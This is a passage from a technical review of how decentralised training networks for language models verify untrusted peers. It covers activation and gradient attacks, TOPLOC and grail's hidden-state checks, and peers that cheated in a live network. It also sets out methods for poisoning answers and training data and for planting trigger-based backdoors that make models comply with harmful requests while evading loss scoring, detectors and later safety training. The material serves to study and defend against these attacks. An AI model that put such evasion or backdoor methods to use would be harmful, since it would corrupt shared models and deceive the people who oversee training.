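Here $h_t^{(r)}$ is the message from peer $r$ at step $t$, and $d$ is the number of peers in the stage. Most tests used $\beta=0.9$ for activations, so a tenth of the new average comes from the current step. The verifier leaves suspicious messages out of the average.

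Comparing peers only with others in the same step works badly. In a test against attackers that sent activations from 100 steps earlier, it banned every attacker, but 77% of the peers it banned were honest. With the running average, the system banned every attacker and no honest peers.

The verifier measures how far each message is from the running average in four ways. Suppose the average is (1, −2, 3, −1). Three of the measures would give:

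| Message | Mean absolute difference | Distance after standardising | Signs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: (1.2, −1.8, 2.7, −0.9) | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0% |
| Doubled: (2, −4, 6, −2) | 1.75 | 0 | 0% |
| Reversed: (−1, 2, −3, 1) | 3.5 | 4 | 100% |

Standardising means subtracting a vector's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which hides the doubling completely. The fourth measure, sliced Wasserstein distance, projects both vectors onto random directions and compares how the resulting values are distributed. A message that fails on any measure counts as suspicious. In a test with mixed attacks, the best single measure, the mean absolute difference, reached an F1 score of 79.0%, compared with 87.8% for all four together. (F1 combines precision, the share of banned peers that were malicious, with recall, the share of malicious peers that the system banned.)

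Each measure also needs a limit, which has to change as the model learns. The verifier keeps the distances of honest-looking messages from the last 100 steps and calculates their quartiles $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$. It flags a message at distance $\Gamma$ if

$$|\Gamma - q_2| \ge k\,(q_3 - q_1)$$

With quartiles of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.24 and $k=1.5$, a distance is suspicious if it is 0.29 or more, or 0.11 or less. The lower limit would catch a lazy peer that sends back something close to the running average. The system widens or narrows $k$ to keep the share of false alarms near a chosen target. If it flags more than half the peers in a stage at once, it treats this as a change in the data and withdraws the flags.

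### Errors passed to later stages

When a verifier flags a message, it tells the later verifiers to ignore anomalies in that batch, so that honest peers aren't blamed for errors from earlier stages. The batch continues through the pipeline, but in the backward pass the verifiers replace the affected gradients with the running average of earlier ones. If the flagged message is a gradient, the peers in the earlier stages receive this average instead. Peers can't tell from the flow of messages that one was flagged.

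A distance about 100 times over the limit leads to an immediate ban. Smaller violations each add one to a counter, and a peer is removed when its counter reaches five. The counter falls by one after 100 clean steps in a row, so an honest peer can recover from an unusual batch. A peer that misbehaves slightly once every 101 steps could stay in the run forever, although the verifiers would still replace the gradients for each message they flagged.

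### Tests with known attackers

Unlike the organisers of Covenant-72B, Dolatabadi and colleagues knew which peers were malicious, so they could count mistakes. Most of their tests trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model for 5,000 steps with 128 peers in 16 stages. In the basic setup, two of the eight peers in each stage were malicious, and a quarter of the attackers were active at once.

Without protection, attacks on the activations could ruin the model. When the attackers sent zeros, the final loss was 11.76, which is about what random guessing would give with Llama 3's vocabulary of roughly 128,000 tokens. With SENTINEL, it was 3.81, the same as in a normal run. The system banned all these attackers, after an average of 6.5 steps, and banned no honest peers.

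The next table shows the results for mixed attacks. The first row includes attacks on both activations and gradients, while the other rows include only attacks on activations.

| Model | Peers | Precision | Recall | F1 | Final loss | Loss without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 0.6 billion parameters | 128 | 83.7% | 92.3% | 87.8% | 3.831 | 3.821 |
| Llama 4, 0.4 billion | 128 | 73.5% | 92.3% | 81.8% | 3.617 | 3.628 |
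| DeepSeek-V3, 1 billion | 90 | 94.6% | 97.2% | 95.9% | 3.421 | 3.393 |
| Llama 3, 4 billion | 176 | 94.9% | 68.6% | 79.6% | 3.714 | 3.668 |

The models are small versions of these architectures. With the largest, almost a third of the attackers escaped a ban. F1 scores are consistently above 90% according to the paper's introduction and above 85% according to its conclusion, but this model's score is below both. The 176 peers were simulated on eight graphics cards in one machine, but a separate test with the 0.6-billion-parameter model used 128 rented cloud machines. In that test, training stayed stable with SENTINEL and broke down without it.

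Two results from a 1.2-billion-parameter model are more worrying. When some peers sent old activations, honest peers received five of every eight bans. The system caught none of the peers that added random noise to their activations, though the loss stayed close to its level in the model's other tests.

### Weak attacks that escape

SENTINEL is much better at catching attacks that quickly ruin the model than those that slow its learning. These are some of the results for attacks on activation gradients in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, which reached a loss of about 3.82 without an attack:

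| Attack on gradients | F1 | Final loss with SENTINEL | Final loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random values | 100% | 3.818 | 9.595 |
| Values from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.826 | 10.157 |
| Noise within the normal spread | 88.4% | 3.943 | 4.176 |
| All signs reversed | 0% | 3.893 | 3.893 |
| 1% of signs flipped | 0% | 3.990 | 3.982 |

The system missed every peer that flipped signs, probably because the signs of honest gradients vary so much from batch to batch that flipped ones don't stand out. Dolatabadi and colleagues call the effect of undetected attacks negligible, but a loss of 3.99 instead of 3.82 means about 19% higher perplexity. The difference is also much larger than the variation between random seeds, which was less than 0.01 when they repeated two other attacks with five seeds.

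Their theory supports the weaker claim that an attacker who stays below the detection limit can cause only a bounded error, which longer training doesn't remove. A lower detection limit gives a smaller bound, but the bound also depends on how much later stages amplify a change. If each of ten later stages can increase a change by half, the change may grow to almost 58 times its original size.

The researchers also tested attackers who knew about the running average, kept their own copy of it and pushed their messages in a fixed direction. SENTINEL caught all of them. But this attack was strong enough to wreck an unprotected run, so the test doesn't show what a patient attacker could achieve with smaller changes.

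A peer could pass every test without doing the prescribed computation, by running an approximation of its layers that takes less compute and sending values that look normal. SENTINEL also doesn't check the parameter gradients that peers in the same stage average, so a network would need robust aggregation for those. Krum and Bulyan each worked with SENTINEL and had little effect on the loss, but the attackers in that test corrupted only the messages between stages.

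### What the operator has to provide

An attacker who controlled a verifier could approve their own messages, so the operator has to own the verifiers. The operator can afford this because verifiers don't need graphics cards. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate $0.154 an hour for a verifier and $1.212 for a peer's machine when training a four-billion-parameter model. With 32 verifiers for 128 peers, the ratio in their cloud test, the verifiers would add about 3% to the hourly cost. A network with a routing program like Agora's already needs computers to relay messages.

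The requirement for an honest warm-up is harder to meet. In most of the tests, every peer behaved honestly for the first 1,000 of 5,000 steps while the verifiers collected normal values. When the researchers started the checks earlier, the system banned too many honest peers. They suggest that an operator could first train a 40-stage model on its own 40 machines, then let the public add 280 more. The operator would therefore need enough hardware to train the model alone, though slowly. It could also use its machines to repeat flagged computations and check whether a peer had cheated.

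The operator must also keep the first and last stages, and most peers in every other stage must be honest. If $b$ malicious peers are spread at random over $p$ stages of $d$ peers each, the researchers guarantee an honest majority everywhere, with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, if

$$b \le \frac{dp}{2} - p\sqrt{\frac{d}{2}\ln\frac{p}{\epsilon}}$$

With 13 stages of 100 peers and $\epsilon = 5\%$, the network can include up to 433 malicious peers, a third of the total. With eight peers per stage, as in most of the tests, the limit is negative, so the formula guarantees nothing. If a quarter of the peers are malicious and they are assigned to stages at random, there is about a 79% chance that at least one of the 13 stages lacks an honest majority. The experiments avoided this by fixing the number of attackers in each stage. A small open network can't do that, because nobody knows which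 peers are attackers.

### Duplication and random checks in a pipeline

The main alternative for pipelines is to repeat the work. According to Dolatabadi and colleagues, the method in a 2024 position paper by Lu and colleagues gives every peer a partner that repeats its computation. With 320 machines, 160 train the model and 160 check their work. Dolatabadi and colleagues credit this method with perfect detection but exactly half the speed of SENTINEL, 6,483 tokens per second compared with 12,966. They present the comparison as conceptual.

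Perfect detection would also require honest partners whose results match. Still, a partner that repeats the work exactly would notice the flipped signs that SENTINEL misses.

Dolatabadi and colleagues also reject random checks because some attacks do serious damage within a few steps, and they cite the loss curves of unprotected runs as evidence. This is a strong argument against using random checks alone, since a persistent attacker usually gets several bad messages through before a check catches one. SENTINEL may take six or seven steps to ban a peer, but it can replace the affected gradients from the first message it flags.

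The argument is weaker for slow attacks, which random checks are good at catching. A peer that flips signs for 300 steps escapes SENTINEL, but recomputing a random 1% of its messages would expose it about 95% of the time. A network could combine SENTINEL with random checks, which would add around 1% to the computation, if the checker has the peer's exact weights and can allow for rounding differences.

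## What changes when peers send generated answers instead of gradients?

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to a problem, a scorer gives each answer a reward, and a trainer computes an update that makes the well-rewarded answers more likely. For a maths problem, the scorer can be a short program that compares the final result with the known solution.

Only the last step involves a gradient, so an organiser can let strangers generate the answers while it computes the update on its own machines. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-week experiment in which the company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way. Peers in such a run can't send a false gradient, but the model learns from whatever text they submit.

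### Why strangers can write the answers

INTELLECT-2 used a variant of GRPO, a common training method that compares answers to the same problem. Each answer gets an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. Suppose the model writes 16 answers, and the four correct ones get a reward of 1 and the others 0. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The trainer makes every token of the correct answers more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely.

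If all 16 answers get the same reward, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them. Prime Intellect kept collecting answers until it had a full batch with non-zero advantages. Partly for this reason, generating the answers took about four times as much computation as training on them, so untrusted machines did roughly 80% of the work.

Peers don't have to exchange anything with one another, and the text they upload is tiny compared with a gradient. They do have to download each new version of the model, a 62 GB file that took 14 minutes on average to arrive. The trainer therefore worked with answers from a model at least two steps old. In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, delays of up to four steps did not slow learning. The delay also leaves time to check an answer before the trainer uses it.

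Prime Intellect ran the trainer, the validators and the servers that distributed the model. Its validators had to check whether the right model had written each answer, whether the answer was to the assigned problem, and whether the reward was correct. A peer could save money by using a smaller model or ending answers early.

### What TOPLOC records

TOPLOC (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) is Prime Intellect's method for checking which model processed a text. It uses the final hidden state, the list of numbers from which a model computes the next token's probabilities. In Llama 3.1 8B, this list has 4,096 numbers per token. These numbers depend on all the model's layers and all the text so far, so a different model or prompt normally changes many of them.

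Every 32 tokens, the peer picks out the 128 largest values, ignoring their signs. These are the most reliable to compare because rounding affects them least. Ong and colleagues recomputed the hidden state at the 2,048th token of 2,000 answers. Among the 128 largest values, 99.5% had the same exponent (the part of a number that gives its rough size) as in the original computation, compared with 91% of all 4,096 values.

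The peer finds the polynomial that passes through all 128 points and stores its coefficients at two bytes each. Storing each value with its position would take six bytes per value. For example, if the value at position 2 is 7 and the value at position 5 is 13, both points lie on the line $y = 2x + 3$, so the peer stores 2 and 3 instead of four numbers. The real calculation uses remainders from whole-number division to avoid rounding errors, and storing the divisor takes another two bytes. The record is therefore 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 bytes per token. For a 10,000-token answer, it is about 81 KB, while the full hidden states would take 82 MB.

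### How a validator checks the record

A model writes an answer one token at a time, and the graphics card reads all the model's weights again for each token. A validator already has the finished text, so it can process all the tokens in parallel. This gives the same hidden states, apart from rounding, because each one depends only on the text up to that token. Jaghouar and colleagues say the check is up to 100 times faster than writing the answer.

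The validator finds its own 128 largest values and evaluates the peer's polynomial at their positions. The polynomial returns the peer's value at each position that also held one of the peer's largest values, and an arbitrary number at any other position.

In the 16-bit format most tests used, each number has an exponent and a mantissa. The mantissa divides the range between one power of two and the next into 128 steps. The validator rejects the record if more than 38 of the record's 128 exponents differ. It also rejects the record if, among values with matching exponents, the mean difference is more than 10 mantissa steps or the median is more than 8. These limits are generous, since ten steps are 4–8% of a value.

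| Test | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Same model, different graphics cards | At most 20 |
| Same model, different attention software | At most 28 |
| Limit | 38 |
| Short hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| Different model | At least 125 |

Ong and colleagues report no false acceptances or rejections, and the gap between 28 and 67 is reassuring. But in the tests with different cards, the answers were only 512 tokens long, while INTELLECT-2 allowed sequences of up to 32,000. Rounding differences grew only moderately with length in the tests, but a false rejection has severe consequences, because INTELLECT-2 expelled any peer whose file failed a check and took part of its stake. Jaghouar and colleagues don't report how many files failed.

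They do say that TOPLOC reliably detects quantised models, which store their weights at lower precision to save computing. Ong and colleagues are more cautious about 8-bit arithmetic, because the margin was so small that detection might require both sides to use the same hardware and software. They also warn that small changes to a prompt or to the weights are much harder to detect.

Recording slowed INTELLECT-2's peers by about 1%. The validators checked only a random part of the submissions and usually finished within a minute. For comparison, Ong and colleagues cite a zero-knowledge system that took 986 seconds per token on a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, proving a 2,000-token answer would take 23 days.

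### Would the same method work for gradients?

Gensyn argues that TOPLOC would fail in training because rounding differences would propagate and grow. The company gives no measurements, but the objection is partly right. When Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50 models on different cards, the models' weights drifted further apart with every step.

Small differences can also grow when a model writes text. If rounding changes a single word, two machines may continue with completely different answers. TOPLOC avoids this by having the validator process the peer's text instead of writing its own answer, so both computations follow the same text throughout. Training has no such text to stop two machines' computations from diverging.

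Replaying short intervals from the peer's own saved weights has a similar effect, and *OVIG* does this successfully with a tolerance. Dolatabadi and colleagues' statistical tests also allow for rounding differences during training. Gensyn's objection therefore applies to comparing the results of long runs, not to tolerance checks in general.

Differences may also grow more slowly in reinforcement learning. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of weights, when rounded to 16 bits, don't change from one step to the next. A weight of 0.01 has to move by roughly 0.00004 to reach a new 16-bit value, but a typical step in their tests was about 0.000003. Rounding could also hide small differences caused by hardware. Those differences would remain in the trainer's 32-bit copy of the weights,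 though, where small changes add up until they alter the 16-bit values. Pretraining normally takes larger steps, so rounding would hide less there.

Every value in a gradient affects the model, which is a more basic problem for TOPLOC than rounding. If a validator compared only the 128 largest values in a billion-value gradient, a peer could change any of the others without being noticed. The hidden state doesn't create this risk because it is only evidence of how a peer processed the text, and the trainer never uses it.

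Miahi and Belilovsky's result also suggests a limit to TOPLOC in reinforcement learning. If two successive versions of the model are almost identical, their hidden states may be too similar to show which one a peer used. A peer could then skip some of the 62 GB downloads. This probably does little harm as long as the peer is only a few steps behind.

### Right hidden states, wrong text

TOPLOC can't establish that the model wrote the text. A peer can write an answer with a small, cheap model and then run the large one over it once, just as a validator would. The hidden states are genuine, so the record passes. INTELLECT-2's validators therefore made several other checks:

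| Check | What passes | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Ending | The answer reaches the maximum length or ends with an end marker that had a probability above 0.1 | Cutting answers short to save computing |
| Token probabilities | Most tokens have a probability near 1, with no second cluster near 0 | Writing with a smaller model |
| Choice of problem | The problems match a draw based on the peer's address, the step and its number of submissions | Picking easy problems or reusing old answers |
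| Reported values | Rewards and advantages are within set limits | Extreme values that distort the update |
| File format | The trainer can load the file | Crashing the trainer |

The check on rewards is weak because peers scored their own answers, and the limits rule out a reward of 1,000 but not a reward of 1 for a wrong answer. A peer could write every answer honestly, then swap the rewards for right and wrong answers and make the trainer reinforce the mistakes. The validators could prevent this by scoring the answers again, which takes little computation for maths problems. For programming problems, they would have to run code from strangers in a protected environment.

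The finished model scored slightly higher than its starting model on maths and programming tests, for example 78.8% compared with 76.6% on the AIME 2024 maths competition. This shows that the system can train a model but, as with Covenant-72B, not how many cheats the checks would catch.

### Cheating in a live network

Grail is a network on Bittensor that pays peers for answers. In its first version, described in Templar Research's *grail-v0*, validators recompute the rewards. They also check the assigned problem, the answer's ending and the probabilities that the peer reports.

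Its own test of hidden states is similar to TOPLOC but stores only four bytes per checked token. The peer takes the 32 largest values, sorts them into coarse size classes, multiplies each class number by a random coefficient and adds up the results. The sum can take 121,921 values, of which the validator accepts at most 201. A random guess therefore has at most a 0.16% chance of passing at one token, and validators check 16. Templar Research calculates a security level of 148 bits from this, which is as strong as modern encryption. But this figure applies only to guessing, and a peer that can run the right model over the wrong text doesn't need to guess.

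Soon after the network started, some peers wrote answers with a smaller model and used the correct model only to produce the hidden states. Others changed the first few words of an answer to give away the solution, and answers became much shorter because the model no longer had to work it out.

The developers responded with a test of token probabilities. For each answer, the validator checks the 10th percentile, which is the probability that only a tenth of the tokens fall below, and in difficult cases it also checks the median. It checks both the whole answer and the beginning, where the altered words were. Honest answers sometimes fail this test, so a peer is banned only if a large share of its sampled answers look suspicious. A peer that fails the hidden-state test is banned immediately for about two hours.

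Unlike INTELLECT-2, grail trains on a batch of answers while validators are still checking it, so a trusted peer that turns malicious can influence one training window, about six minutes long, before the validators catch it. Templar Research says that this didn't destabilise training in its experiments, but bad answers can do lasting harm without destabilising training.

Like Gauntlet, grail discourages multiple accounts through its payment rule, but it uses the fourth power of a peer's output instead of the square. If a peer splits its work evenly between two accounts, each earns a sixteenth of the original score, so together they earn an eighth.

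Miahi and Belilovsky report a later deployment over the public internet that used the grail proof with a seven-billion-parameter model on maths and programming problems. The network may have changed since then. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), the founder of Covenant AI, the company behind grail, announced in April 2026 that he was leaving Bittensor.

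Templar Research concedes that its checks don't formally rule out speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text for the large one. *DiFR* (2025) tests more directly how a peer chose its tokens. A model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities. In *DiFR*, the peer and the validator generate the same random numbers from a shared seed, add them to the scores of the possible tokens and pick the highest total. If the totals for three tokens are 2.1, 2.4 and 0.8, the peer should pick the second. Rounding might explain a different choice if two totals were almost equal, but not a choice of the third token, which is 1.6 behind. The shared seed also stops a peer from generating many answers and choosing which to submit, provided that the peer can't choose the seed.

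### Poisoned answers

A correct answer can still teach the model something harmful. Most scorers check only the final result and the format, and GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a peer hides unwanted content in the reasoning of a correct answer, the trainer reinforces that content along with the rest.

In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) measured how well this works. They trained four copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on a separate peer that learned from everyone's answers. One peer was malicious and supplied a quarter of the answers. It could send only text and knew the correct solutions, but when the researchers withheld the solutions in tests of two attacks, neither attack was stopped.

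The experiments covered four goals and two defences. In one defence, a likelihood check, a peer runs its own copy of the model over an incoming answer and requires every token to be among the 50 most likely at that point. In the other, a separate 14-billion-parameter model reads each answer and sets the reward to zero if it finds mistakes or irrelevant content.

| Attacker's goal | Effect on honest models without a defence | Likelihood check | Judge model |
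|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an irrelevant phrase | Almost 100% of answers | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Use an outside code library that the attacker may control | Over 50% of answers | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Get a particular sum wrong | About 90% of relevant answers | Failed | Worked only after about 50 rounds |
| Write needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Failed | Failed |

The phrase attack reached almost 100% success within 40 rounds. The attacks also worked on a three-billion-parameter model, though most took longer. Better models produce more correct answers of their own, so a poisoned answer stands out less from its group and has a smaller advantage.

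The likelihood check missed the wrong sum because the model assigned the wrong digit a fairly high probability. Neither defence stopped the long answers, which were correct and came from the model being trained. Blagoev and colleagues suggest limiting answer length, but the limit would have to suit the task, since some problems need long answers.

The judge also rejected about a quarter of the good answers in a separate test. A 32-billion-parameter judge accepted 96% of the good answers, but it also accepted 37% of those with the inserted phrase, compared with about 4% for the smaller judge. When the model in training judged the answers itself, it learned to accept everything. The researchers didn't test attackers who know about the defences, and they warn that such attackers might write text to manipulate the judge.

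Whether an attack works also depends on how the network assigns problems. When several peers answered the same problem, the phrase attack failed if only a very small share of peers were malicious, because the poisoned answers had to compete with honest ones. When each peer chose its own problems, the wrong-sum attack still worked with few attackers. INTELLECT-2 doesn't let peers choose their problems, which would make that attack harder.

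TOPLOC would not detect any of the four attacks, since the right model can process a poisoned text as easily as any other. INTELLECT-2's probability check might also miss a short insertion, because six unlikely tokens are 0.06% of a 10,000-token answer and would barely change the overall distribution. A token-by-token check would be more likely to find them. Blagoev and colleagues argue that exact repetition would be the perfect defence. If all peers use the same model, a public seed and Gensyn's RepOps library, anybody can regenerate an answer and compare every word. They didn't build this, and it would bring back the slower software and the hardware restrictions that TOPLOC avoids.

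## How do poisoned updates get in, and which checks notice them?

Suppose an attacker wants a shared model to write insecure code whenever a request contains a certain rare phrase. In data poisoning, the attacker publishes web pages that pair the phrase with insecure code, the organisers include those pages in the training data, and honest peers train on them. An attacker who joins the network as a peer can also poison their own update. They can train on examples of this pairing that nobody assigned to them, or directly change the values in their update or in the weights they hold.

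| How the poison gets in | Re-execution | Robust aggregation | Loss scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples in the shared data | Misses it | Misses it | Usually misses it |
| A peer trains on other data than assigned | Catches it if data and seed are public | Limits large changes only | Usually misses it |
| A peer edits its update directly | Catches it if data and seed are public | Limits large changes only | Catches it only if ordinary loss suffers |

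A validator who repeats a peer's work gets a different result if the peer added trigger examples or edited the update afterwards. If the validator accepts results within a tolerance, a small enough edit can still pass. When the poison is in the shared data, the validator trains on the same trigger examples and gets the same poisoned update.

Robust aggregation doesn't help with poisoned shared data either, because the peers whose batches happen to contain the trigger examples are honest and their updates look ordinary. A dishonest peer can't get a huge update past a robust rule, but small ones may be enough. Baruch and colleagues also used their small-shift method, described earlier, to plant backdoors. The corrupt machines trained towards the backdoor but kept each change within the normal spread of honest updates, and the finished image classifiers were about as accurate as before.

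### Why the loss gives little warning

A backdoor has no direct effect on the score if its trigger doesn't appear in the text on which Gauntlet measures the loss. A peer can add a few hundred trigger examples to its assigned text and still pass the test for copying, because it has trained on all of that text. If it also trains on extra clean text, it may get one of the highest scores and have its update included in the average.

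In experiments by Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, 2026), 16 participants fine-tuned a language model together, and one of them planted a backdoor meant to make the model refuse any request containing the word "BadMagic". Among the attacker's direct neighbours in the network, the trigger worked 48–63% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Yet the loss on ordinary text was within 0.011 of that in networks that excluded the attacker. In two of the four settings, the networks with the backdoor had slightly lower loss, perhaps because 70–85% of the attacker's training examples were clean and useful.

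Even someone who knew the trigger would have noticed little at first. In one setting, the refusal rate stayed close to normal for the first 12 of 24 rounds, then climbed to 78% for the worst-affected honest participant. The honest participants averaged the attacker's weights into their own and passed the result on to their neighbours, without ever training on a poisoned example.

Earlier research concerned federated learning, in which phones, hospitals or other participants train on private data and send updates to a server. In *How to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2020), Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that a single participant could plant a backdoor by scaling up its update enough to offset the averaging. The averaged model then ends up close to the attacker's, especially late in training, when honest updates are small. Scaling all updates to a similar length, as in the Covenant-72B run,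 removes most of this advantage. An attacker would then have to push the model over many rounds or control several of the peers whose updates are averaged.

### About 250 poisoned documents

Researchers used to express the amount of poison an attacker needs as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, which would be hard to add unnoticed. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. Anthropic ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

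The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text. In each case, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They trained every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens, which taught the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

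The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's text by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 by the end of training for all four model sizes. With 100, no attack succeeded. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, but this didn't noticeably weaken the backdoor.

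In a second set of experiments, the researchers kept training Pythia, an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. However, when the researchers packed many poisoned examples into the same batch, it took more of them in total to teach the switch. They suspect that the poison has to appear over a certain number of successive training steps. The number of examples was also decisive when they fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger.

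The backdoor in Pythia faded slowly when the researchers continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The rate depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they couldn't identify a rule from only three data points. If fading is common, poisoning works better near the end of a run, which is easy for an attacker to time if the organisers have published the planned length.

Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Writing gibberish is much simpler than writing code that works but contains a security hole, so the number for a more useful backdoor could be higher. The results also don't extend beyond 13 billion parameters, though they give no sign that the number would start to rise with size.

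If 250 documents are enough to poison a model, random inspection of a shared dataset is almost useless. At the average length of the poisoned documents, 260 billion tokens make about 155 million documents. Reading 10,000 of them at random would give a 1.6% chance of finding one of the 250. An automatic filter would probably remove documents full of gibberish, but fluent text with insecure code could pass.

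In the Covenant-72B run, one peer processed 5,760 sequences of text per round, so 250 poisoned ones would have made up only about 4% of a malicious peer's work in a single round. But the study by Souly and colleagues doesn't show that this would plant a backdoor in the shared model, because they trained each model directly on the poison. A Covenant-72B peer trained its own copy and sent only a small part of its update each round, which was then averaged with about 16 others. Much of the backdoor could be lost in this process, although a peer could send poison again in the next round.

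### A backdoor planted from the middle of a model

In a pipeline, a peer may never see the training text. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a peer could still plant a backdoor. They say the earlier attack on pipelines only damaged the model, which shows up in the loss. They wanted a model that performed normally on its assigned task but answered dangerous requests when a trigger word was present.

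The researchers split a Llama model with one billion parameters into four stages and gave the attacker control of the second. The attacker could change only the weights in that stage and had no access to the model's input or output text, but knew the original model and which layers it held. Both facts are hard to keep secret in an open network, because peers need the weights to do their work.

The other three stages were honest, and the group fine-tuned the model on conversations about finance. The loss on held-out finance text was almost the same with and without the attack. The share of dangerous requests that got a safe response fell from about 80% without the attack to 6% with it when the trigger was present.

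The researchers then gave the finished model additional safety training, which taught it to refuse dangerous requests. When the trigger was present, the model still answered more than 60% of them. The same training did remove a cruder version of the attack. Organisers therefore can't count on later safety training to remove a backdoor.

Ersoy and colleagues tested only one small model, and the attacker was the only peer in its stage. In a network like Agora, peers in the same stage average their weights, so honest peers would dilute the attacker's changes. The researchers didn't test any defences, but loss scoring would probably have failed because the loss barely changed. SENTINEL checks the messages between stages, and nobody has reported whether the altered stage's activations would look unusual. Re-execution should reveal weight changes that didn't come from the gradients, but the validator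 would need the peer's exact weights before and after the step and the messages the peer received in between.

### Comparing how several copies behave

Searching a finished model for backdoors is unreliable if the attacker controlled the training. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) tested Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger in an image classifier. Neural Cleanse missed half of the backdoored models when the attacker trained on the poisoned images at a hundredth of the normal learning rate.

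The researchers' own method, RTTD (Replicate Training To Detect), assumes that a client pays a cloud provider to train a model and can pay other providers to repeat parts of the work. Proof-of-learning, an earlier method also developed under Jia's lead, compares weights. RTTD instead compares how the resulting models behave, so the providers can use different hardware and process the data in a different random order.

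The main provider trains the model in intervals of, for example, 2,000 steps. For some randomly chosen intervals, the client sends the same starting model and instructions to all the other providers, then measures how differently each pair of returned models behaves. Honestly trained models should differ by similar, small amounts. A backdoored model has learned a second task, so its differences from the others should be larger and more varied.

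With 16 providers, there are 120 pairs of models. If the client assumes that at least eight providers are honest, at least 28 of these pairs consist of two honest models. The client sorts the differences between paired models by size and finds the 28 consecutive values that vary the least. The main provider passes if a statistical test shows that its model's differences from seven others fit this cluster. The client can test every other provider in the same way.

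The researchers measured behaviour with a method called Zest, which hides random parts of reference images and records how each model's predictions change. It then estimates which parts of each image most affect that model's predictions. Two models that rely on the same parts are close by this measure, even if their weights differ.

Each of 15 experiments, mainly with image classifiers, had 16 providers, eight of them malicious and using different backdoors or triggers. According to Jia and colleagues' detailed results, RTTD caught all 120 malicious providers and wrongly flagged one of the 120 honest ones, a false alarm rate of 0.8%. They summarise this as identifying 99.6% of malicious providers, but that figure is the share of all providers judged correctly (239 of 240). Honest providers also passed when the model they received already contained a backdoor. This is fair to them, but a client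 who misses the interval when the attack took place won't find the backdoor by checking later ones.

If the client repeats $m$ intervals of $k$ steps each, the other $n-1$ providers together perform $mk(n-1)$ additional steps. As with other spot checks, the chance of catching an attack confined to one step is at most the share of the run that is repeated. In one of the test runs, which had 45 intervals, repeating nine would give a 20% chance of checking the attacked interval. The extra computation would equal three full training runs with 16 providers, or 1.4 with eight. Measuring the differences would add further computation.

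The client can't reduce the number of providers much further, because the statistical test needs about six honest ones to be more than 95% accurate. With eight providers, three quarters must therefore be honest. Another test gave correct results with five providers, but the researchers chose its threshold to fit their own experiments and don't claim it would work elsewhere.

A more serious problem for an open network is that RTTD assumes malicious providers don't cooperate. An attacker with many Sybil identities could return the same backdoored model from each account, and these copies would form a tight cluster. When five of 15 returned models came from one attacker, RTTD still identified them correctly. Jia and colleagues expect many errors if there are as many colluders as honest providers.

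They also tested attackers who knew about the comparison. An attacker who trained with a very low learning rate could defeat a comparison of weights, but not Zest. Other attackers trained their backdoored model to imitate a clean one on partly hidden images, and RTTD still caught them, even when they knew which reference images the client would use. *OVIG* later reported that an attacker who changed chosen predictions without using a trigger got past RTTD in at least one setting. The results against adaptive attackers are therefore encouraging for backdoors that use a trigger, but they don't cover every targeted change.

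RTTD is also limited to models that sort inputs into categories, because Zest works only with those. The researchers tested it on a language model that assigned news articles to topics, and it correctly judged all five providers. A model that writes text would need a different measure of behaviour, which they leave to future work. If the client's own dataset contains poison, all the honest providers learn the same backdoor and pass.

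### Repeating one step for the last layers

A validator with access to the peer's data can check a language model more cheaply by repeating only part of each step. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, call their version of this Proof-of-Training-Steps. The validator starts from the same weights as the trainer and runs the declared batch through the whole model. It then calculates new weights only for the last layers and accepts the step if

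$$\lVert W^{\text{validator}} - W^{\text{trainer}} \rVert_2 < \epsilon$$

where $W$ contains only the weights of those last layers. If the trainer secretly used poisoned examples, the gradients for these layers should be different. Skipping the backward pass through the earlier layers saves most of the work. In the best case, the check was three times as fast as the training step. If a validator checked every step at that speed, it would add about a third to the computing time.

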